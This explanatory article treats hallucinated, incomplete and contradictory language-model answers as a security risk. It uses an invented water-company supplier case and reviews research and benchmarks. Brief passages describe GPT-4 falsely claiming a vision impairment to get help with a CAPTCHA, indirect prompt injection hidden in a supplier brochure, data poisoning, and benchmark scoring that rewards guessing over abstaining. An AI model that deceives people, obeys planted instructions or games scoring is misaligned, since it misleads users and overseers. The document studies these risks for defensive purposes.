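# Hallucinated and fragmented AI answers as a security risk in professional work

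## What hallucinated and fragmented answers are, and when they threaten security

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a vast body of writing. Its output reads fluently whether or not it is correct. Researchers call it hallucination when the output states false or unsupported content as fact. An answer can also fail because it leaves something out or contradicts itself. These failures threaten security when a person or another program relies on the answer to decide what to trust, what to install or whom to let into a network.

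In an invented case, a security analyst at a water company has to decide whether a supplier, Norvane Controls, may connect its monitoring devices to the company's network. The analyst gives a model a folder of documents about Norvane and asks for a one-page assessment. According to the assessment, Norvane holds a current certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but Norvane has never held one. The assessment also omits a warning, on page 31 of an audit report in the folder, that Norvane's devices install software updates without checking who signed them. Its second paragraph places all customer data in Ireland, while its fifth places customers' support logs in Singapore. The page reads perfectly well despite the false claim, the missing warning and the contradiction.

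### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is often one token, a rare name several. The model takes in all the tokens so far (the question, any documents, whatever part of the answer already exists) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. For an input x, the probability of an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ is therefore a product:

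P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

No term in this formula stands for truth. The model often produces true statements because training has made them likely continuations, and it produces false ones the same way. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats false output as a natural result of this design. NIST adds that the problem matters most in long, open-ended answers and in fields that demand expert knowledge, both common in professional work.

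Two runs of the same question can differ because the software usually draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose that after the words "Norvane's certificate is" the model assigns 0.6 to "current", 0.3 to "unconfirmed" and 0.1 to "expired". About three runs in ten will then produce "unconfirmed", and since every later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the answer may differ too. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token, z, by the temperature T before converting scores to probabilities, so token i gets a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). A low T concentrates nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, but outputs can still vary because of rounding differences in the hardware, a changed search result or an update to the model by its vendor.

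Repeating a question is therefore a poor test of a fact. With the numbers above, two independent runs would both give "current" 36% of the time. If the model assigned a probability of 0.95 to the same false word, both runs would give it about 90% of the time, and their agreement would reflect only how likely the model is to produce that word.

Many products add retrieval, a search step that finds documents and places them in the model's input so that the answer can draw on them. The analyst does this by hand with the folder. Retrieval often makes a correct answer much more likely, but the model still generates the answer one token at a time, and if the search misses page 31, the input won't include the warning.

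An agent is a system in which a model's output triggers actions, such as running code, querying a database or sending a message, and the results return to the model as new input. An agent in the water company might write the assessment and then add Norvane to the list of approved suppliers itself. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of AI security risks. In its September 2026 announcement (OWASP, 2026), Steve Wilson, who founded a widely used list of this kind, spoke of a shift from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously. A person normally has to act on a chatbot's false statement before it has consequences, whereas an agent may act on one without anyone involved.

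### What counts as hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition combines two standards, comparing the output either with the world or with a text that the model received.

Researchers call output that contradicts a supplied text an intrinsic hallucination, and output that adds something the text does not support an extrinsic one. A second division, which Alansari and Luqman take from earlier work, separates failures of faithfulness (to the input or the user's instructions) from failures of factuality (about the world). The two divisions cut across each other, and a sentence such as "Norvane holds a current certificate" can fall into different categories depending on what the folder says and whether the certificate is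 in fact current.

| What the folder contains | The actual state of affairs | Measured against the folder | Measured against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about certificates | Norvane never had one | Unsupported addition (extrinsic) | False |
| An audit recording that the certificate lapsed | It lapsed | Contradiction (intrinsic) | False |
| Nothing about certificates | Norvane has one | Unsupported addition (extrinsic) | True |
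| An old brochure advertising a certificate | It has since lapsed | Faithful | False |

The sentence in the third row is true, but Alansari and Luqman still count such additions as hallucinations. In their example, a model correctly names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, then adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, which may be right but appears nowhere in the reference text. An analyst who has to show where each claim came from would still need to find a source for that date. The fourth row is more worrying for security because the model did exactly what the analyst asked, and whoever wrote the brochure in effect wrote the assessment.

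Besides factual errors, Alansari and Luqman count two other kinds of answer as unfaithful: those that ignore an instruction, such as a whole paragraph when the user wanted one sentence, and those with inconsistent reasoning, such as giving 50 instead of 30 as the value of 5 + 5 × 5. Measured rates of hallucination depend heavily on which of these a study counts.

The term "hallucination" is disputed. Computer-vision researchers once used it almost approvingly, for adding plausible detail to a blurred image of a face. In psychology it means a false perception, but a language model perceives nothing when it produces a false sentence. The argument for "confabulation" is that clinicians use it for invented memories that a patient offers sincerely, so it refers to statements and doesn't imply lying. NIST chose it as the heading for this risk, and notes that some commenters objected to "hallucination"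 and "fabrication" for attributing human characteristics to software. That objection applies equally to "confabulation", which also comes from the study of human minds. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that talk of hallucination makes plain errors look like charming quirks of the system. Shaw has a point, but most of the research uses "hallucination", and the word does little harm if it describes the output and implies nothing about an inner life.

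Hallucination also does not imply deceit. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could produce the same sentence for different reasons. It may have lacked the information and produced a plausible completion. Training that rewarded agreement may have pushed the output towards what the user already believed. Or the system may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, which the false belief serves.

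Shi and colleagues use the term "strategic deception" only when an objective drives the falsehood. They require functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. As an example, they cite GPT-4's false claim to have a vision impairment, which it made to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. They also call ordinary hallucination "behavioral deception", because they define deception by its effect on the recipient's beliefs. People ordinarily reserve the word for deliberate cases, which is useful in practice because the two problems need different remedies. Changes to training can reduce hallucination, while a system that misleads in pursuit of a goal calls for ways to detect and constrain its objectives.

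### Fragmented answers

The false certificate is a hallucination by any definition, but the missing warning is not by most, because an assessment can omit what the reader most needed even when every sentence in it is true. "Fragmentation" is a working label, not an established technical term, for an answer whose parts do not form a complete and consistent whole. A reader can see it as omission, truncation or contradiction.

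Omission means that relevant true information is missing, and it is hard to measure. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and found that all of them tested for fabricated content but only nine (18%) tested for omission. They explain that a test for omission has to specify in advance what the answer should contain. The analyst has the same difficulty, because noticing that the warning is missing requires already knowing about page 31, and the analyst asked for a summary to avoid reading that far.

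Truncation means the output stops before it is finished. For example, a list introduced as twelve software flaws ends after the eighth, or a program lacks its last lines. A break in the middle of a sentence is obvious, but one between two items may go unnoticed, particularly if the list is read by another program that has no expected length to check it against.

An answer is contradictory when its statements cannot all be true, as with Ireland and Singapore. Fragmentation and hallucination overlap here because at least one of the statements must be false. NIST's definition of confabulation includes output that contradicts earlier statements in the same context. A reader can tell from the answer alone that it contradicts itself, but not which statement is wrong.

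### Integrity, accidents and attacks

Security specialists commonly describe their work as protecting three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Integrity means that information stays accurate and complete and that nobody alters it improperly. Availability means that people can use information and systems when they need them.

A false answer damages integrity first. Once the analyst copies the certificate claim into the company's supplier register, the register is wrong. An authorised employee made the entry with a valid password, so controls that keep outsiders from altering records did not prevent it. The missing warning also damages integrity, because it leaves the register incomplete. Confidentiality and availability may suffer later. If the company connects Norvane's devices, an intruder could send them a forged update and use it to read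 company data or shut down pumps. A false report that Norvane had suffered a breach might also harm availability, without any intruder, by leading the company to disconnect equipment it needs.

That last case and the original assessment are both accidents. In an attack, somebody deliberately arranges for the false answer or profits from it. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, gives a scenario of each kind. In the accident, a company offers a medical chatbot without making sure that it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. In the attack, criminals experiment with coding assistants to learn which non-existent software packages the assistants tend to recommend, then publish malicious packages under those names and wait for developers to install them. The model makes the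 same kind of error in both scenarios, but in the attack the criminals have found that they can predict it.

Attackers can also cause false answers. NIST describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. An instruction hidden in Norvane's brochure to leave out audit findings would produce the same missing warning as an accidental omission. The analyst could not tell from the assessment which had happened. The distinction matters mainly afterwards, because an attack calls for a search for whatever else the attacker touched, as well as a correction.

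### The objection that hallucination is only a quality defect

Many engineers would say that none of this belongs under security because a wrong answer is a bug. Companies have always had faulty spreadsheets and careless reports without calling them breaches. Security usually concerns adversaries, and if every costly mistake counts as a security incident, the term no longer helps a security team decide what to work on.

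Official guidance gives this view some support. NIST names confabulation as one of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, but lists information security as a separate risk. A footnote suggests one possible grouping of the twelve, which places confabulation among malfunctions and information security under misuse by humans. NIST also lists the qualities of trustworthy AI that each risk affects, and it includes "Secure and Resilient" for information security but not for confabulation. Its wording on confidentiality, integrity and availability covers the AI system and its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces), but not whether an answer is true.

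In the same document, NIST says the risk arises when users believe false content, often because of its confident tone, and then act on it or pass it on. Its example is a false summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST also has a heading for "information integrity", which includes being able to verify information, trace it to its sources and follow its chain of custody, and it notes that confabulations can feed misinformation at scale. NIST therefore establishes that false output is a risk for organisations to manage and can corrupt the information they depend on, but not that the risk belongs to the security team.

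In its 2025 entry on misinformation, OWASP calls it a core vulnerability of applications that rely on language models and lists security breaches among its possible results, along with legal liability and damage to reputation. OWASP identifies hallucination as a major cause and says the damage is worse when people accept output without checking it, a related problem it calls overreliance. Why trained professionals do this is a question about automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. The entry is broad, and one of its examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a traveller about fares and led to a legal case that the airline lost. The error cost the airline money and embarrassed it but put no system or secret at risk, so a sceptic could fairly call it a customer-service failure.

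Earlier editions of the list were based on practitioners' votes. In the 2026 edition, votes carried 75% of the weight and data on 6,639 real incidents carried the rest, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incident data, and the entry rose from ninth place to seventh. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the definition also widened to cover incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The word "incomplete" means that the definition includes omissions.

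The incident count shows that false output causes recorded harm more often than practitioners supposed. But some of the incidents came from a database of AI harms, which are not necessarily security breaches, so the count cannot show how many a security team would have considered security incidents. Incident records can also understate a risk. Prompt injection ranked first, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. According to OWASP, organisations work hard to block it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record.

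The stronger argument is that people now connect model outputs to systems that act on them. The leaders of the OWASP project, quoted by Help Net Security, point out that outputs generate code, infer the state of systems and authorise actions, and for that reason they call misinformation "a system-level failure". If a program grants access because a model's output describes a supplier as certified, the access control depends on that description being true, and an error in it is a vulnerability even if nobody has exploited it yet. Security teams already treat ordinary programming mistakes this way. They count a missing check in a login page as both a quality defect and a vulnerability, even before an attacker finds it.

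By this reasoning, the sceptic is right that many hallucinations don't threaten security. An invented date in a retirement party speech doesn't endanger anything that anyone protects. The assessment of Norvane is different because a decision about access to a water company's network depends on it. Its false sentence about a certificate would have been harmless in a draft that nobody used.

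## Why models invent facts, and how often

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust the base model with example answers, human ratings and automatic scoring, so that it follows instructions and, ideally, declines questions it cannot answer. Both stages help explain why an assessment might credit Norvane Controls with a certificate it never held. Pretraining leaves gaps in what the model has learned, and the usual ways of scoring answers favour guessing over admitting that it doesn't know.

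### Facts without a pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a base model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, also asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

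The proof compares generating a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement: count a statement as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then show that

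err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of test items it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

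The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test, so each one has a weight of 1/(2|E|). When the model wrongly accepts an error, its test score worsens by that amount, but it generates the error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Rejecting valid statements can also lead to errors in generated text. If much of the training text consists of statements the model rates below the threshold, a calibrated model must place about the same amount of probability below the threshold. Valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

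A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model mislabels 10% of the items in the birthday test, it will generate wrong birthdays at least 19% of the time.

Birthdays make the test hard because no pattern connects a name to a date, whereas spelling follows patterns and models rarely misspell words. To estimate how many patternless facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use the share that appear exactly once in its training data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on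 at least about 20% of birthdays.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With sr for the share of facts seen once and N for the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, an sr of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term grows to about 0.9 and there is no guaranteed minimum, so the result is informative only for very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above sr, so the bound could not be much higher in this setting.

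Whether Norvane holds a certificate is like a person's birthday, in that a model can't infer it from other facts such as the company's name or products. It may be recorded on only one page in a register. By contrast, models almost never get the capital of France wrong, because it appears in countless documents.

Academic references fit this pattern less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training data, yet models have often invented references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, suggests we can trace these errors to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter-counting errors have a similar origin. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered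 "2" or "3" in ten trials, because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the set of plausible statements is finite. The result about facts seen once also assumes that each question has one correct answer, independent of all the others, and only one way of writing it. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier. Real training text contains mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates.

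Calibration is the most important assumption. The argument for it is that pretraining would remove any simple miscalibration. If scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down improved the model's predictions, training would already have done so. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

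The bound does not apply directly to products, because they go through post-training, which can break calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and returned "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a terrible model of language. OpenAI likewise writes in its plain-language summary that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain.

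Later papers have mostly extended or reinterpreted the theory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) builds on a 2024 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 paper defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper allows any definition of error, but its conclusions about false statements depend on assuming that the training text is true.

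*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) separates arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them, from systematic ones, which follow from rules. It also reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, hallucination varied with the novelty of the training data in the way the theory predicts. The simulations are good evidence for the mechanism, but they cannot show what share of a commercial model's errors it causes.

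Another possible cause is limited storage. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) relates the problem to filters, compact data structures that record which items belong to a set and save space by sometimes accepting an item that does not. A model with limited room for facts would make similar mistakes, even about facts it had seen. This account is compatible with the first and might explain invented references better.

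### Scoring that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on reward guessing instead. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and abstaining is much better.

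If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for a guess that is 20% likely to be right | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, a slip that the 2026 article corrects.)

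Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 on it, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

The scoring method changes how models rank on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on it. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error subtracts a point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. When the researchers told both models to guess every time, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test reflected abstention rather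 than a lack of knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple way of reducing errors on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score per question, with one point deducted for each wrong answer, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score rose for the other three models, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the change for all four. The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. With open rubrics, the method improved scores for all four models at every penalty, including zero.

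However, stating the rule in the prompt did not make the models cautious enough. Without the added consistency step, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. Users also rarely tell a model how serious a mistake would be for them. The experiment is strong evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix. It is weaker evidence of how much those scores contribute to hallucination in released products, because developers may treat abstention differently in their internal tests and training rewards.

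A model that abstains to avoid errors can also withhold correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulated model that is well calibrated and wrong on 25% of questions. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would give only 36 of its 75 correct answers. Good calibration doesn't prevent this because it concerns averages. A model that reports 75% confidence on every question, and is right three times in four, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Changing the penalties would encourage such a model to abstain but wouldn't help it identify which answers to withhold. An operator who needs many answers quickly may well prefer the less cautious model and check its work.

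### The "don't answer" circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for the point inside a model where it either abstains or answers. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, by tracing how its features influence one another to produce an output. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and a group of features that work together is a circuit.

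IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that researchers found the model declined unfamiliar questions by default. When a familiar name appears, features for a "known entity" override that default, sometimes wrongly.

Suppose Norvane advertises heavily, so its name appears on thousands of pages in the training data, but none of them mentions a certificate. When the analyst asks about the certificate, the familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model generates an answer with no stored fact behind it. If the analyst had asked about an obscure supplier, the model would have been more likely to answer "I don't know". On this account, the risky subjects are the half-familiar ones, which are common in professional work, such as a well-known company's minor subsidiary or a famous judge's lesser rulings.

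Anthropic's evidence concerns one small model from 2025, and it is a hypothesis that this misfire explains hallucinations in general. In English-only tests, other researchers have found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The circuit is consistent with the statistical argument. Rare facts leave gaps in the model's knowledge, and a familiar name can stop the model from abstaining when it encounters one of those gaps.

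### False premises

Sometimes the user's question contains a false assumption. For example, "When did Norvane renew its ISO 27001 certificate?" assumes that Norvane had one. In most text, a question like this is followed by a date rather than a challenge to the question, so a model is likely to give a date even if there was no certificate.

In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues planted invented details in patient cases and gave the cases to several models. The models elaborated on the details as if they were real, and the researchers describe the models as highly vulnerable to this kind of prompt. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, notes that medical experts helped design the test and assess the answers. It also classes the test as unlike real practice because the misrepresentation was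 intentional. That describes the prompts fairly, but a mistyped test name or a note copied from another patient's file can give a model the same false text by accident.

Models differ widely in how often they accept a false premise. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 species names that the researchers had made up. Each model was asked to group the species by how much is known about it, and the prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for an unknown species. Of 11,399 replies, 66% correctly gave "NA" and 33.6% assigned a group to a species that does not exist. The rate of such false assignments ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Both models had the same permission to abstain, so telling a model that it may answer "I don't know" does not guarantee that it will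 do so when it should.

### Current rates

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both what models know and whether they abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, each with a short exact answer. Models answer without documents or search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and to treat abstaining as better than being wrong. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so an error lowers the score as much as a correct answer raises it, and an abstention counts as 0. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document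 describing that model's testing, uses a similar "net score".

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test cannot explain the rise.

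Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines as wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The lowest rates on the new version are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Together, Carbon's rate and its net score of 54 imply that it answered about 59 questions in 100 correctly and about 5 incorrectly, so the 11% does not mean that one answer in nine was wrong. Carbon declined or only partly answered most of the questions it did not get right, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score of 54 to mean that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information.

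Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of questions incorrectly, giving it a hallucination rate of roughly 69% by the benchmark's definition. Which of the two models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable leads by 68 to 59 with no penalty, but Carbon leads by 44 to 2 if each error loses 3 points. A water company deciding whom to let into its network is closer to the second case.

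The difference between knowledge and restraint also appeared earlier in 2026, on the older questions. GPT-5.5 was then the most accurate model, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, but of the three models compared below, it was the least likely to abstain when it lacked the answer. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, quoted the benchmark's hallucination rates at that time: 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights.

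HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, is closer to ordinary professional use than tests that ask short questions without search. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, it has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model, playing the user, adds two follow-up questions to each. The benchmark grades the claims in the answers by checking whether each cited source exists and supports what the model attributes to it. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. Without search, the same model hallucinated in about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search and 53.8% without. Newer models have since replaced both.

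Search helped more, in relative terms, with finding real sources than with reporting them accurately. On the research questions, it cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references that failed the first check from 38.6% to 7%. The share that failed the second check, because the source did not support the claim, fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. An operator who confirms only that a cited paper exists will therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

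### Why rates from different tests do not compare

GPT-5 has taken several of these tests, with very different results.

| Test | Task | What the rate measures | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented species | Classify a made-up name, with "NA" allowed | Failures among all replies | 2.5% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, no stated penalty for errors | Wrong answers among all questions | About 44% |
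| HalluHard | Three-turn professional conversations, no search | Hallucinated cases | 71.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, 2025 version | Hard short questions, no search, prompt favours abstention | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 81% |

Part of the spread is arithmetic. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 answered 49% correctly, about 44% incorrectly and left the rest unanswered. Apply the AA-Omniscience definition to those same replies and the rate becomes 44/51, or 86%. Going the other way, the 81% in the last row amounts to about 49% of all questions. (The model's settings also differed: the last figure is for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.)

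Definitions of abstention differ too. Suppose a model replies, "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1987." *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether open models follow stated scoring rules, has one grading rule that counts any reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure". AA-Omniscience counts a reply as not attempted only if it gives no answer, so its grader would mark the date right or wrong. The 2026 study also counts a reply as an abstention when a reasoning model runs out of tokens before finishing. Neither approach is unreasonable, but a hesitant or long-winded model will look better under the 2026 study's rules.

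The rest of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. GPT-5-nano was the best of 57 models at rejecting invented species, but it hallucinated in 85.1% of cases on HalluHard. Rejecting a made-up name is much easier than supporting every claim in a legal discussion with a real source. The effect of model size can even reverse from one task to another. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family on HalluHard, but the smallest GPT-5 model beat the full-size one at rejecting invented species.

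Hallucination rates also depend on whether the model is given the relevant material. Vectara, a search company, runs a leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a document they are given. In October 2025 it listed Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate of the models tested on medical scans, at 51.7%. Adding the patient's clinical context reduced the rate across all the models in that study from 83.5% to 67.4%. A vendor could truthfully quote the 0.7% figure to a hospital that planned to use the product on X-rays, even though that figure measures only document summaries.

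*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results because the study designs, models, settings, measures and definitions of hallucination all differed. An organisation choosing a model will learn more from a small test on its own documents and questions than from any published average.

### Low rates in long documents

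Most benchmarks score one answer at a time, but a professional report contains many claims, and each one adds to the chance of an error somewhere. Suppose the Norvane assessment makes 40 factual claims, each independent of the others and 99% likely to be right. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one error. That chance rises to 87% if each claim is 95% reliable and falls to 4% if each is 99.9% reliable. For a 95% chance of no errors, each claim would have to be about 99.87% reliable.

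Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses Norvane with a similarly named company may get the address, the directors and the certificate wrong together. In the extreme case, where the 40 claims are either all true or all false, only 1% of assessments contain an error, but every claim in those assessments is false. The average number of false claims per assessment is still 0.4, as it is when errors are independent, but a spot check is more informative because checking one claim shows whether the rest are true. If errors are independent, an analyst who checks three claims and finds them all correct still faces a 31% chance of an error among the other 37.

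## How answers become incomplete or contradictory

Checking an assessment claim by claim, however thoroughly, tests only what the assessment contains. Suppose an alert comes in overnight from the water company's remote-access server, which engineers use to reach the pump controls from outside. The security team takes the server offline and gathers forty pages of logs and notes. A model condenses them into six lines for the duty manager, who has to decide whether to reconnect it:

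1. At 02:14 a maintenance engineer's account logged in from an address in Portugal.
2. The login used the correct password and a valid one-time code.
3. The engineer is on holiday in Portugal this week.
4. The session lasted eleven minutes and sent no commands to the pumps.
5. A scan of the server found no malware.
6. The team reset the engineer's password at 08:30.

All six lines are true, and a manager who reads them will probably reconnect the server. But the logs also show that at 02:21 the session created an administrator account, which is still active. With that line in the summary, the manager would keep the server offline, because resetting the engineer's password doesn't stop whoever controls the new account from coming back.

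A colleague now compares each of the summary's six lines with the logs, and all six match. They would also match if nobody had created the account, so the manager can't use the check to find out whether someone did. Checking the statements in a summary shows whether each one is true, but it doesn't reveal facts that matter to the decision and were left out. The colleague might notice the 02:21 entry while looking up the length of the session, but only by reading more of the log than the check requires.

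### Omission

A fact can be missing from an answer because the model never read the source that contains it. Research agents search for documents and turn them into a report with citations, but one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, according to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). Other facts are missing from the published research itself, because studies that find no effect often go unpublished. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points out that models may not correct for this when they summarise a body of research.

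Facts that reach the model may still have little influence on its answer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments in which models answered best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of a long input, and noticeably worse when it was in the middle. In another test from that review, the question and the relevant passage had no words in common, and the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% on inputs of 32,000 tokens. Security logs contain many passages that share no words with the questions people ask about them. For example, a manager may ask whether anyone broke in, while the log records the creation of a new account as a terse system command.

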